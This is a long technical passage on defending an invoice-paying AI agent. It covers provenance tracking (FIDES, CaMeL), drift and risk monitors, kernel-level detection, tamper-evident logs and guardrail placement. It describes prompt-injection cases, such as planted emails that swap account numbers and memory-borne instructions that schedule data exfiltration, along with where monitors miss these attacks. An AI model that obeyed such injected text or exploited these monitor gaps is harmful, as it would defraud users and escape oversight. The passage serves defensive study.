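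Sometimes the agent needs to know something about a hidden value. FIDES can pass the variable to a second, isolated model that has no tools and must answer in a set format, such as yes or no. A policy may let the planning model read a yes-or-no answer, because one bit leaves little room for an injected instruction. But if the isolated model relies on the email to answer whether a clerk has confirmed the account, a false "yes" is enough to release a fraudulent payment.

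The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The middle columns are the percentages of tasks completed without an attack.

| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
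| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The attack counts reflect a manual review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with policy checks, but Costa and colleagues judged that none of them was real.

With checks on, FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and 16 points more with a stronger model, o1. The checks still prevent some tasks from being completed, partly because of what the tasks require. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the transaction, as intended. An agent that pays whatever an invoice requests would have much the same problem.

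The zero for FIDES depends on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo targets it, but no company has a list of the attacks its own systems will face. If a company labels a supplier portal as trusted and an attacker can edit it, FIDES will pass on the attacker's account number even if its logic is correct.

FIDES also only guarantees control over explicit flows, in which data moves into a tool call. In an implicit flow, untrusted data influences which action the agent takes without appearing in it. Costa and colleagues left implicit flows out because tracking them would block too many legitimate calls. On their own benchmark, Cai and colleagues found that FIDES detected 17 of 40 implicit flows and reported a flow in 94 of 140 scenarios that had none. Their tool, NeuroTaint, detected 37 of the 40 and reported a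 false flow in only one of the 140. But it reported false flows in all 14 control scenarios where several sources covered the same topic, compared with 9 for FIDES. This matters for invoices because the email and the supplier's record contain the same names and, in an honest session, the same account number.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from untrusted data even more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the data the tools return, and writes a Python program for the task. A quarantined model with no tools extracts or summarizes whatever the program needs from untrusted text. CaMeL runs the program, tracks which sources each value depends on, and checks a policy at each tool call.

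For an invoice, the program might read the email, have the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and look up the supplier's account number. It would then pay if the account numbers match and ask a clerk if they don't. The email's contents can affect which branch runs but can't add a new branch, such as a call to `change_bank_details`, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the email.

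CaMeL is therefore very good at stopping attacks that need the agent to take an extra action. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), it resisted all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, even without policy checks. But a fraudster who only wants to replace an account number doesn't need an extra action. If the program pays whatever account the invoice names, the false number is a value in an approved plan, and only a policy on that argument can stop it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The invoice company would need these checks despite the drop in task success, and the Slack result provides little evidence of how well they work.

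Other tests of CaMeL come mainly from papers that propose alternatives, and its task success varies with the underlying model. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, while SecureClaw completed 59. In *CapLite* (2026), 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL across fifteen small models. Three looser defences in the same comparison completed more tasks under attack but let through 214, 435 and 676 attacks.

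A low attack success rate is less impressive if the agent does very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) examines 5,581 CaMeL runs in which the attack failed but the agent left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them (84%), the agent made at most two tool calls, so some agents may have stopped before reaching the text that contained the attack. It is better to compare designs by how many attacked runs end with the attack failing and the agent finishing its task. For CaMeL in the SecureClaw test, 195 of 629 runs did.

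CaMeL's protection assumes a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents that each ran CaMeL, and found that untrusted text handled by one agent could become part of another's instructions. On their multi-agent benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with a version that also carries labels between agents. Garby and colleagues also identify gaps within a single agent, including a retry loop that runs outside the tracked part of the program and can reveal which attempts the policy blocked.

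Both designs also use more tokens. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, CaMeL used the most tokens of the defences compared, with 2.82 times the input tokens of an undefended agent for the median task. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL design adds 1.88 times the undefended agent's total tokens and a FIDES design adds 29.6 times that total. The FIDES design adds so many because it sends the full history to the planning model at every step.

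### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels that can only become more restrictive tend to spread until they cover most of what an agent does, which is called label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how far a better arrangement of agents can reduce it. They simulated groups of agents on tasks of 20 tool calls, without running a language model. Some calls introduced sensitive data, and they measured the share of calls that introduced the restrictive label or ran with it.

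Direct links between agents limited the spread of the label because data did not pass through intermediaries that would pick it up. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, routing everything through a central agent raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Giving all the sensitive calls to a few agents also limited the spread, as did using more agents, though using more agents could increase the number of links to monitor quadratically. None of these arrangements eliminated label creep, even when every agent had exactly the direct links that the task required.

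The invoice company could use the same idea by having one agent read emails and fill in fixed fields, while another makes payments and never reads an email. The account number would still be untrusted, so the company would need a controlled way to make it trusted, called endorsement. The clerk's telephone confirmation is an example.

Another approach is to attach labels more precisely. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into a tool call and drops the labels of the others. With the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels on AgentDojo, but in 3.9% of episodes it also dropped a label that should have stayed. No attack got past the integrity policy in that test. However, a policy that relies on estimated labels has an error rate, much like a scanner, and loses the certainty that makes provenance checks attractive.

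*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how finely to label a model's context as an open problem. Another is that agents sometimes have good reason to follow outside documents, as an invoice agent does all day. There is also little evidence about complete paths from source to sink. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the whole provenance chain. Good scores on parts of the path would not help the invoice agent as long as its memory tool discards the labels halfway.

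### Three kinds of drift

An agent's behaviour on a task, the statistics of its inputs, and the model itself can all drift. Each kind of drift calls for a different comparison.

| What changes | What the detector compares | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on the task | The current session with reference sessions | Harmful sessions look different from honest ones |
| Input statistics | Recent invoices with earlier ones | The earlier period was normal, and the detector measures the feature that changed |
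| Model version | Old and new model on the same sessions | Those sessions resemble current work |

Suppose 5% of invoices normally ask for a change of bank, and last week 14 out of 100 did. If the true rate were still 5%, the standard error would be √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.022, so 14% is about four standard errors above normal. A wave of fraud could explain this, but so could a bank merger that gave many suppliers new account numbers. The detector can show that something has changed, but it doesn't identify false invoices, and a single one would barely affect its result.

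A new model version can behave differently on the same inputs. To check for this, the company has to run both versions several times on a fixed set of sessions, because a model's answers to the same input vary between runs. In a hypothetical case, the old version looks up the supplier before paying in 196 of 200 runs, and the new one does so in 170. That difference matters even if both versions pay every test invoice correctly.

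### Predicting an unsafe ending

Task drift is the only one of the three that a detector can catch early enough to save the current session. ProbGuard and SafetyDrift try to catch it early by estimating how likely the session is to end badly. Both use a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state.

Consider an agent that can send email, unlike the invoice agent, and has just read a confidential file. From then on, each step has a 0.05 probability of an unsafe send, a 0.20 probability of finishing safely and a 0.75 probability of continuing (all illustrative). Let r be the probability that the session eventually ends in an unsafe send. The agent either makes one now or continues and faces the same risk again:

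r = 0.05 + 0.75r, so r = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20.

The probability of a safe ending is 0.80. If the company requires at least 0.90, the monitor raises an alert.

The alert appears as soon as the agent reads the file, before anything has gone wrong. It also appears in every session that reaches this state, although four out of five would have ended safely according to the model. Small errors in the probabilities can also change whether an alert appears. If an unsafe send had a probability of 0.02 and continuing had 0.78, the risk would be 0.02 / 0.22 ≈ 0.09, which is too low to trigger an alert. That is a difference of three events in 100 observed steps.

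Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, learn the chain from recorded runs. Experts first choose a set of yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The answers define the state, so n questions give at most 2ⁿ states. ProbGuard counts how often the runs move between states and adds one to each count, so that a possible but unobserved transition does not get a probability of zero. If nᵢ is the number of observed moves from state i, nᵢⱼ the number that went to state j, and k the number of states that can follow i, the estimate is

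P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + k).

At each step, ProbGuard compares the probability of remaining safe with a threshold θ. If the probability is too low, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. In simulated household tasks with GPT-4o mini, the results were as follows:

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
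| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings preserved far more of the agent's usefulness, but only because the agent often responded to them, so they cannot replace a gate on a payment.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on driving software that did not use a language model. It warned before the violation in all seven scenarios, although at θ = 0.3 the lead time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. On safe drives, the false-alarm rate was zero at θ = 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. A threshold that suits one setting may therefore be useless in another, and neither the household nor the driving tests show what value would suit invoices.

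The researchers built each chain from only 30 runs per task or scenario. By their analysis, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take at least 530 runs for the household tasks. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the chosen questions captured everything relevant. For the invoice agent, one question would have to be whether a clerk has confirmed the account number. Without it, honest and fraudulent changes of bank pass through the same states and receive the same risk.

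SafetyDrift, from Dhodapkar and Pishori, describes the agent's state with three fixed features: the most sensitive data it has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 runs to estimate the transition probabilities between levels for each of four task types. If P is the matrix of these probabilities, the chance of a violation within h steps is the entry of Pʰ for the current level and "violated". In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85.1% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% from any level.

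On 72 test runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 violating runs, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and 4 of the 34 safe ones. A keyword rule flagged 17 violating runs and 19 safe ones (counts calculated from the published percentages).

The type of task could account for all of the monitor's apparently strong result. In the full set of 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without checking anything the agent does, would catch 180 of the 186 violations and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori gave the test set roughly the same proportions, so the rule would flag about 37 of the 38 violating runs there and 4 of the 34 safe ones, which is at least as good as the monitor's result. The test is therefore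 little evidence that tracking the agent's state adds anything to knowing the type of task. The invoice agent has only one type of task, so knowing the type would not help to monitor it.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised forever. This follows because their chain has no state for finishing the task. Removing the safe ending from the example above would raise the eventual risk from 0.20 to 1. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, and they base the monitor on the risk within a few steps.

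### What the detectors cover for the invoice agent

The next table shows which threats to the invoice agent each detector could catch. "Yes" means that the detector has the information it needs, though it may still miss cases. The last column lists assumptions that no component guarantees.

| Threat | Injection scanner | Provenance check | Drift detector | Assumption without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
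| Email with planted instructions | Yes | Yes, if they lead to a payment | Only if the agent's steps change | The scanner receives all the text that the model reads |
| False account number from a hacked mailbox | No | Yes, if the policy requires a trusted number | No | Labels survive in the agent's notes |
| False account number in a source the company trusts | No | No | No | Trusted sources are correct |
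| Model copies a digit wrongly | No | No | No | The model copies numbers exactly |
| Agent pays without looking up the supplier | No | No | Yes, for task drift | The reference sessions are correct and varied enough |
| Sudden rise in requests to change banks | No | No | Yes, for input statistics | The baseline period was free of fraud |
| New model version with different habits | No | No | Yes, for model versions | The company knows when the version changes |
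| Clerk confirms a false number | No | No | No | The clerk calls a number from the original contract |

Two detectors can catch planted instructions, but the benefit of having both depends on whether they miss the same emails. For three of the threats, none of the detectors has the information it needs. The confirmation form and its gate would deal with two of these, the false number in a trusted source and the wrongly copied digit, because the gate checks the final account number however it got there. But if a clerk confirms a false number, the gate will accept it. The company could reduce that risk by having a second employee repeat the call before any large payment to a new account.

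## Building one event record that every component can use

No detector guarantees the assumptions that labels survive in the agent's notes and that the company knows when the model version changes. Both depend on what the pipeline records while the agent works. An *event record* is the shared, ordered log of what happened in a session, which all the components read from or write to. Without one, somebody has to compare separate logs to match the scanner's score for an email with the payment it led to.

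### What counts as one event

The components of the invoice pipeline work with different units. An injection scanner works on a piece of text, a provenance check on a tool call and its arguments, and a drift detector on a sequence of calls or a whole session. A monitor in the operating system records processes and the files they open. When the agent pays an invoice, one component may log a single event and another several hundred.

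Agent frameworks differ too. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some report the program a model wrote and its output, some send a tool request and its response as separate messages, and some run branches in parallel. The AgentTriage system, which is used after something has gone wrong to work out what the agent did, has a small adapter for each framework that translates its records into 13 common event types, such as a tool call, a memory write or a guardrail decision.

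AgentTriage treats an attempt and its result as separate events that share a call identifier, and a retry gets a new identifier. If the result never arrives, the attempt doesn't count as executed. Suppose `schedule_payment` times out and the agent's retry succeeds. A log with one line per successful call would show one payment, although the bank may have received two requests. Logging each attempt separately gives the company a record of the timed-out call, whose outcome it needs to check.

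AgentTriage accepts three kinds of link between events: a parent that the framework or its adapter reports, a shared call identifier, and a recorded mapping from a field in one event to an argument in another. It does not accept matching text alone as a link, which is sensible for invoices because the same account number often appears in several places.

Ying and colleagues tested AgentTriage on five frameworks. Three supplied their own call identifiers, and the adapters created them for the other two, so links based on the created identifiers are only as reliable as the adapter. On 120 cases with independently checked answers, AgentTriage got 85.8% completely right, including the evidence for each conclusion. The best alternative scored 17.5 percentage points lower but used the same event format, so the comparison measures the analysis and gives little evidence about the format. The analysis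 also misses any event that an adapter doesn't capture.

### A minimal record for the invoice agent

If the harness records a model response, a tool call and a result at each step, the six steps of the fraudulent session produce 18 events. The table shows the record for event 14, the call to `change_bank_details` at step 5. All values are illustrative.

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Session, step, event and call | Session 412, step 5, event 14, call c5 | Lets every component refer to the same event |
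| Parent event | Event 13, the model response that requested the call | Connects causes without relying on timestamps |
| Actor | Invoice agent | Separates the agent's actions from a clerk's |
| Tool and arguments | `change_bank_details`, supplier 88, account ending 7731 | Gives a gate the exact values to check |
| Source labels | Account number: outside email, event 3 | Gives the provenance check the true origin |
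| Model version served | The version named in the provider's response | Shows when the model changes |
| Verdicts | Provenance check 2.1: review; drift detector 1.4: allow | Keeps each component's output separate |
| Observed effect | Pending; event 15 will hold the result | Separates a request from a completed change |

Each verdict should also record which text the component received and the threshold it used. Otherwise, a low score for the first half of a long email looks the same as a low score for all of it.

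The observed effect should come from the system the agent acted on. After `change_bank_details`, the harness can reread the supplier's record and store its contents. The agent's own statement that it updated the record is weaker evidence.

The record should also include people's actions. When a clerk enters a confirmed account number on the form, the record should contain an event that lists the clerk as the actor. The drift detector can then distinguish an honest change of bank from a fraudulent one.

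The company can test the record by trying to use it to check each requirement. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule needs a field that no relevant event has, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent complied, however many events the record contains. The requirement about account numbers, for example, needs the source of each number. Without that field, an automatic check would have to guess the source from matching text.

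Some detectors will need more than this minimum. In their paper on system-level threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues propose what to log for each of 14 categories of threat. A detector needs the raw text as well as a cleaned version to find invisible characters that break up suspicious words. If the harness stored only cleaned text, a detector added next year could not search last year's emails for these characters. A detector that looks for instructions in tool results can use the type and length of each field and the result's position in the prompt.

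### Comparison with OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for records of running software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start time, end time and status. Spans from the same run share a trace identifier, and each can link to the parent span that led to it. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this structure to record agents built with nine frameworks. The company could use the same structure for the session, event and parent fields.

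OpenTelemetry also has conventions for naming what generative AI systems do, including its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. These are still at the "Development" stage, so their fields can change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release from it by 21 August.

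According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.38 added details of tool calls and an event for evaluation results, which could hold a component's score. But none of the changes it lists for versions 1.37 to 1.41 adds a source label for a piece of data, a verdict that stops an action, or confirmation of an effect outside the agent. The company can add custom fields for these, but other vendors' components won't recognize them without an adapter.

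OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming each span after the model that the client requested. A provider may change the model version behind that name, so the drift detector should use the version in the response.

Two components can both follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still use different field names. *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* says that existing software on version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old format unless someone switches it over. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A detector that looks only for the new name would find no provider in older records, and might treat the provider as unchanged. The event record should therefore include each event's format version, and one adapter should translate old names before any component reads them.

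### Carrying a label through memory and scheduled jobs

A source label is useful only if it stays with the data until the payment. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) study agents that run continuously, keep memories, schedule jobs and read messages from strangers. In their main example, an attacker emails a tip about a "daily health-check" that includes a web address. The agent summarizes the email in its memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check, and the agent schedules a job that sends data to the attacker's address. The request came from the owner, so checking who made it doesn't reveal the attack.

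Their defence gives each incoming item b a set of source tags, τ(b), which identify the channel, the sender and the device. A second set, Π(b), collects the sources that contributed to the item. When the agent makes something new from items b₁ to bₙ, it inherits all their sources:

Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ)).

The function f can be a summary, a translation or a tool call. In the example, code outside the model tags the email on arrival and copies the tag to the summary in memory. When the agent retrieves the summary, the code adds the tag to the current session's sources. The text of the new tool call also inherits the tag, so rewording the attacker's tip does not remove it. Before the scheduler accepts the job, a gate finds the email's sender among the sources and blocks the job unless the owner approves that exact action.

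Maloyan and Namiot prove that this works if every read and write passes through their code and the approval channel is secure. They specify ten points where the code must intervene, and have built five and connected them to stand-ins for parts of a real agent's scheduler. When they relied on a security warning in the model's context, the model still created the job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials.

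They planned a larger study with at least 200 runs per condition and 50 harmless tasks, but had apparently not published any results by October 2026, so there is no measurement of how much legitimate work the gate would block. The gate treats everything in the session's context as a source of the action, so it would stop every invoice payment unless the owner approved it, as the policy checks on a basic agent would. The company could carry labels the same way but apply its policy to each argument separately, as FIDES does.

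Storing labels with notes and supplier records would fix the loss in the fraudulent session:

| Step | Label on the account number with plain-text notes | Label with stored labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1, `read_email` | Outside email | Outside email |
| 2, `save_note` | None | Outside email |
| 3, `read_notes` | Internal | Outside email |
| 5, `change_bank_details` | Internal | Outside email |
| 6, `schedule_payment` | Internal | Outside email |

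If the accounting software has no column for labels, the harness can keep a separate table that lists each supplier's account number and its source. If the number in the supplier's record no longer matches the table, someone has changed it outside the harness, and the harness should treat the new number as untrusted.

Summaries make labels less precise. The agent reads a whole batch of emails before writing its notes, so the cautious rule labels every note with every sender. The label still shows that the account number came from outside, but not which email supplied it. The harness can preserve that detail by extracting each account number from its email and storing it in a separate field labelled with that email alone.

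A payment due in 30 days is a scheduled job that runs long after the session that created it has ended. If the job keeps the label and the identifier of the original email, the gate can check them again on the due date. If the packaging supplier reports a hacked mailbox in the meantime, the company can also find every pending payment whose account number came from that mailbox.

### Application logs and operating-system evidence

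The harness can record only what passes through it. If the agent runs a script that converts PDF invoices to text, the harness records one command, whatever else the script does. The operating system has more information because a program must send it a request to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Each request is a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

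*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a script that uploads the user's private keys and then runs the check it is supposed to run. The agent's log contains one successful command, but the system calls include one that opens a key file and another that connects to an outside server.

They tested rules for such calls on five malicious scripts, one for each kind of attack. The agent was told to use one of the scripts in 25 runs and did so in 18. AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those 18 runs, and in none of the other seven or of 25 further runs without the instruction. All four misses came from the same script, which added an attacker's server to a code project's settings. The change stayed inside the agent's workspace, where the rules allow writes. With only one script per kind of attack, the test gives little idea of how many other attacks the rules would miss.

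In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources of evidence on the same 4,047 sessions. They trained or prompted ten detectors to find attacks using application records, system calls or both. The application records included the user's prompt, the tool descriptions and the agent's transcript. The table shows the average ROC AUC for four of the twelve kinds of attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors' training data or examples included these kinds of attack.

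| Attack | Application records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Poisoning the audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Planting misleading references in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The agent's transcript contains neither the reading of the credentials nor the copying, so application records do little to reveal them. Misleading references, by contrast, change the text the agent reads but leave no distinctive system calls. For attack families absent from the training data, seven of the ten detectors did best with both application records and system calls. XGBoost, a standard classifier, improved from 0.750 with its better single source to 0.850 with both. The best result, 0.922, came from a fine-tuned language model that used only system calls.

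These figures probably make the evidence look more complete than it is. A session counted as malicious only if at least one source contained a known sign of the attack's effect, so the figures leave out attacks with no such sign. The row for poisoning the audit log is also based on only 11 malicious sessions.

The rules matter a great deal. King and colleagues also tried the default rules of Falco, an open-source tool that checks system calls, and got 0.572 on unfamiliar attacks. AgentSpy uses Falco with rules written for agents. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the company should write rules based on what its own tools normally do. For example, a rule could flag the PDF converter if it opens a password file, since it has no reason to do so.

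System calls would not help detect the false account number. The harness connects to the accounting system and sends a payment in both the honest and the fraudulent session. The calls differ only in the data they send, which these monitors do not inspect.

To add system calls to the event record, the company has to know which session each one belongs to. King and colleagues ran every session in its own container, an isolated environment with its own recorder. They checked 8,240 events from 30 sessions, run three at a time, and found none in the wrong log. The method does not cover an agent that was already running when the recording began, so the company would need to start each session in a new container. The harness could then record which process each tool call started, and add the files that process opened and the servers it contacted to the observed effect.

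### Making the record usable as evidence

Nian and colleagues give five conditions for a record that an auditor can rely on. It must describe the important actions in enough detail to reconstruct them, and include surrounding context such as retries, blocked attempts and approvals. It must have the fields needed to decide whether the agent followed each rule, and identify who or what was responsible. It must also be protected against unnoticed changes.

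An event record can have four levels of protection against tampering. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, an append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, a hash chain exposes changes to entries. At the fourth, a digital signature lets an outsider check the record without trusting the system that produced it.

A hash chain uses a function H that turns any text into a short code. For a good function, nobody can in practice find two texts with the same code. The code for each entry depends on the entry eᵢ and the previous code, where ‖ means joining two texts:

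hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

Here is a chain of three entries. The codes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Code |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | `read_email`, account ending 7731 | h₁ = H(e₁) = 4b9e |
| e₂ | `change_bank_details`, account ending 7731 | h₂ = H(4b9e ‖ e₂) = a07c |
| e₃ | `schedule_payment`, €4,180 | h₃ = H(a07c ‖ e₃) = 5d12 |

Suppose someone changes the account number in e₂. Recomputing h₂ no longer gives a07c, which reveals the change. If they also replace h₂, h₃ no longer matches. Someone who can replace every later code can make the whole chain consistent again, so the company should regularly copy the latest code to a place where nobody with access to the log can alter it.

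If the harness never records `change_bank_details`, the other two entries still form a valid chain, so the chain cannot reveal the omission. The chain also cannot show that an entry is true, so if the harness wrongly records that a clerk confirmed the account, the false statement stays in the record. To find missing payments, the company can compare its record with the bank's list, which the harness does not control.

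Nian and colleagues report that protecting the record can take little time. Aegis, a gate that checks each tool call against a policy and signs a hash-chained record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and at most 14.7 milliseconds in 95% of calls. These times include the policy check, so signing and chaining alone should take less.

### Keeping information that later components need

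Privacy rules may require the company to hide account numbers in its logs. If it replaces every number with the same row of asterisks, later components can't check whether the paid account matches the confirmed one. The harness can instead replace each number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same number always gives the same code, so a component can compare two codes without access to the numbers. If the code didn't depend on a secret key, an attacker could use the known formats of account numbers to compute codes for likely numbers and look for a match.

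Redaction can also conflict with a hash chain, since removing text from an old entry changes its hash. One solution is to keep sensitive text in a separate store and put only a keyed hash of it in the chain. The company can then delete the text without breaking the chain, but nobody can rescan it afterwards.

The retention period should be at least as long as the longest delay between a cause and its effect. If the company deletes emails after 14 days, the original email will be gone when a 30-day payment falls due. A drift detector that compares this month's invoices with last year's needs a much longer history, though it may need only totals. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, though an invoice agent probably isn't high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters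 Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

The storage needed depends mainly on system calls. King and colleagues recorded about 3,500 events per session on average, compared with 18 in the invoice agent's application record. At 200 sessions a day and 500 bytes per event (both illustrative), the system calls would take up 350 megabytes a day, or about 128 gigabytes a year. AgentSpy reduces the volume by leaving out frequent calls, most of which use a file or connection that is already open. The log still identifies the file, but it may lack the data needed by a detector that measures how much a program sent.

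Keeping only a random sample of sessions saves more space but breaks links between them. If the company keeps 10% of sessions, and the account number arrives in one session and the payment happens in another, it has a 1% chance of keeping both.

A complete record can still be misleading if a clock is wrong. Suppose the agent pays at 10:00:00 and a clerk confirms the account at 10:00:01, one second too late. If the harness's clock is two seconds fast, it records the payment at 10:00:02, and the confirmation appears to have come first. AgentTriage doesn't infer causes from time, but it does use timestamps to choose the latest completed action for analysis, so a wrong clock could make it examine the wrong action. The invoice company can have a single program number all the events in a session as they arrive. The gate should also add to the payment event the identifier of the confirmation it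 used, so that a later check does not have to infer the order from the clocks.

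## Connecting the components: order, timing and decision rules

With a shared event record, a gate can look up the clerk's confirmation before a payment goes out. The company still has to decide when each component runs, what the harness does with each verdict, and what happens when no verdict arrives. Ordinary code carries out these decisions, and a bug in it can make the pipeline fail even if every component works.

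### Where each check runs

A check can run at four points in the agent's loop, and each point involves a different trade-off:

| Point | Delay | Context | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model reads an input | Added to every input | The new text, but not what the agent will do with it | Can keep the text from the model |
| Before a tool call | Added to every checked call | The exact arguments, plus any history the harness supplies | Can stop the call |
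| After a tool result | Added to every checked result | The returned text or the actual effect | Can stop later steps, but not the call's own effect |
| After the session | None for the agent | The whole trajectory | Can stop only effects that are still pending or reversible |

The injection scanner belongs on the result of `read_email`, because a check there runs before the model's next turn. Checking the result of `schedule_payment` can only detect a mistake after it has happened.

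Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that replaces most requests for the user's approval with automatic checks. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe scans each tool result before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection. A second language model approves or blocks tool calls before they run. Calls that only read or search files skip this check, as do edits inside the project folder, which users can review through version control. The check therefore mainly delays calls that could do real damage.

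The gate receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness leaves out tool results because they may contain injections, and it leaves out the agent's explanations because they might persuade the gate to allow something harmful. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the gate worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request. But without tool results, the gate can't trace where a value came from. If a command names a job the user never mentioned, the gate can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. It also couldn't trace an account number, so the invoice pipeline would need to pass it the provenance labels from the event record as well. Code outside the model writes those labels, so they don't expose the gate to the email's text.

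A check can also finish too late, even if it starts at the right point. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, checks on user input run in parallel with the model by default, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time a check raises an alarm. Developers can instead make the model wait for the checks to finish. They can also attach checks to individual tools, but only to function tools they define themselves. These checks don't cover the built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and applying edits. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, because input checks run only for the first agent in a chain.

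The toolkit pauses the run for human approval and saves its state, so a clerk can answer the next day. By then the supplier's record may have changed, so the clerk should approve an exact account number and amount, and the gate should compare both again when the run resumes.

### Ways to combine verdicts

Suppose n components check the same action, with miss rates m₁ to mₙ and false-alarm rates f₁ to fₙ. If any of them may block, a harmful action gets through only when they all miss it. If all must agree before the harness blocks, a single miss lets it through. Assuming independent errors, the combined rates are:

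- Any may block: misses = m₁m₂…mₙ, false alarms = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)
- All must agree: misses = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − mₙ), false alarms = f₁f₂…fₙ

With three components that each miss 20% of harmful actions and stop 5% of harmless ones (illustrative), the results are:

| Rule | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One component alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any of the three may block | 0.8% | 14.3% |
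| At least two must flag | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three must flag | 48.8% | 0.01% |

The 0.8% is optimistic because components often miss the same cases. The all-must-agree rule also makes little sense for components that look for different things. An injection scanner can't detect a false account number, so requiring its agreement would let through every payment that has one.

A weighted score adds up graded results and compares the total with a threshold. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes a system for agents that run continuously, with gates on inputs, tool calls and finished responses. A language model scores each action on several features. Each feature has an importance and a magnitude, both up to 5, and for n features the total is

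D′ = Σ(importance × magnitude) / 25n.

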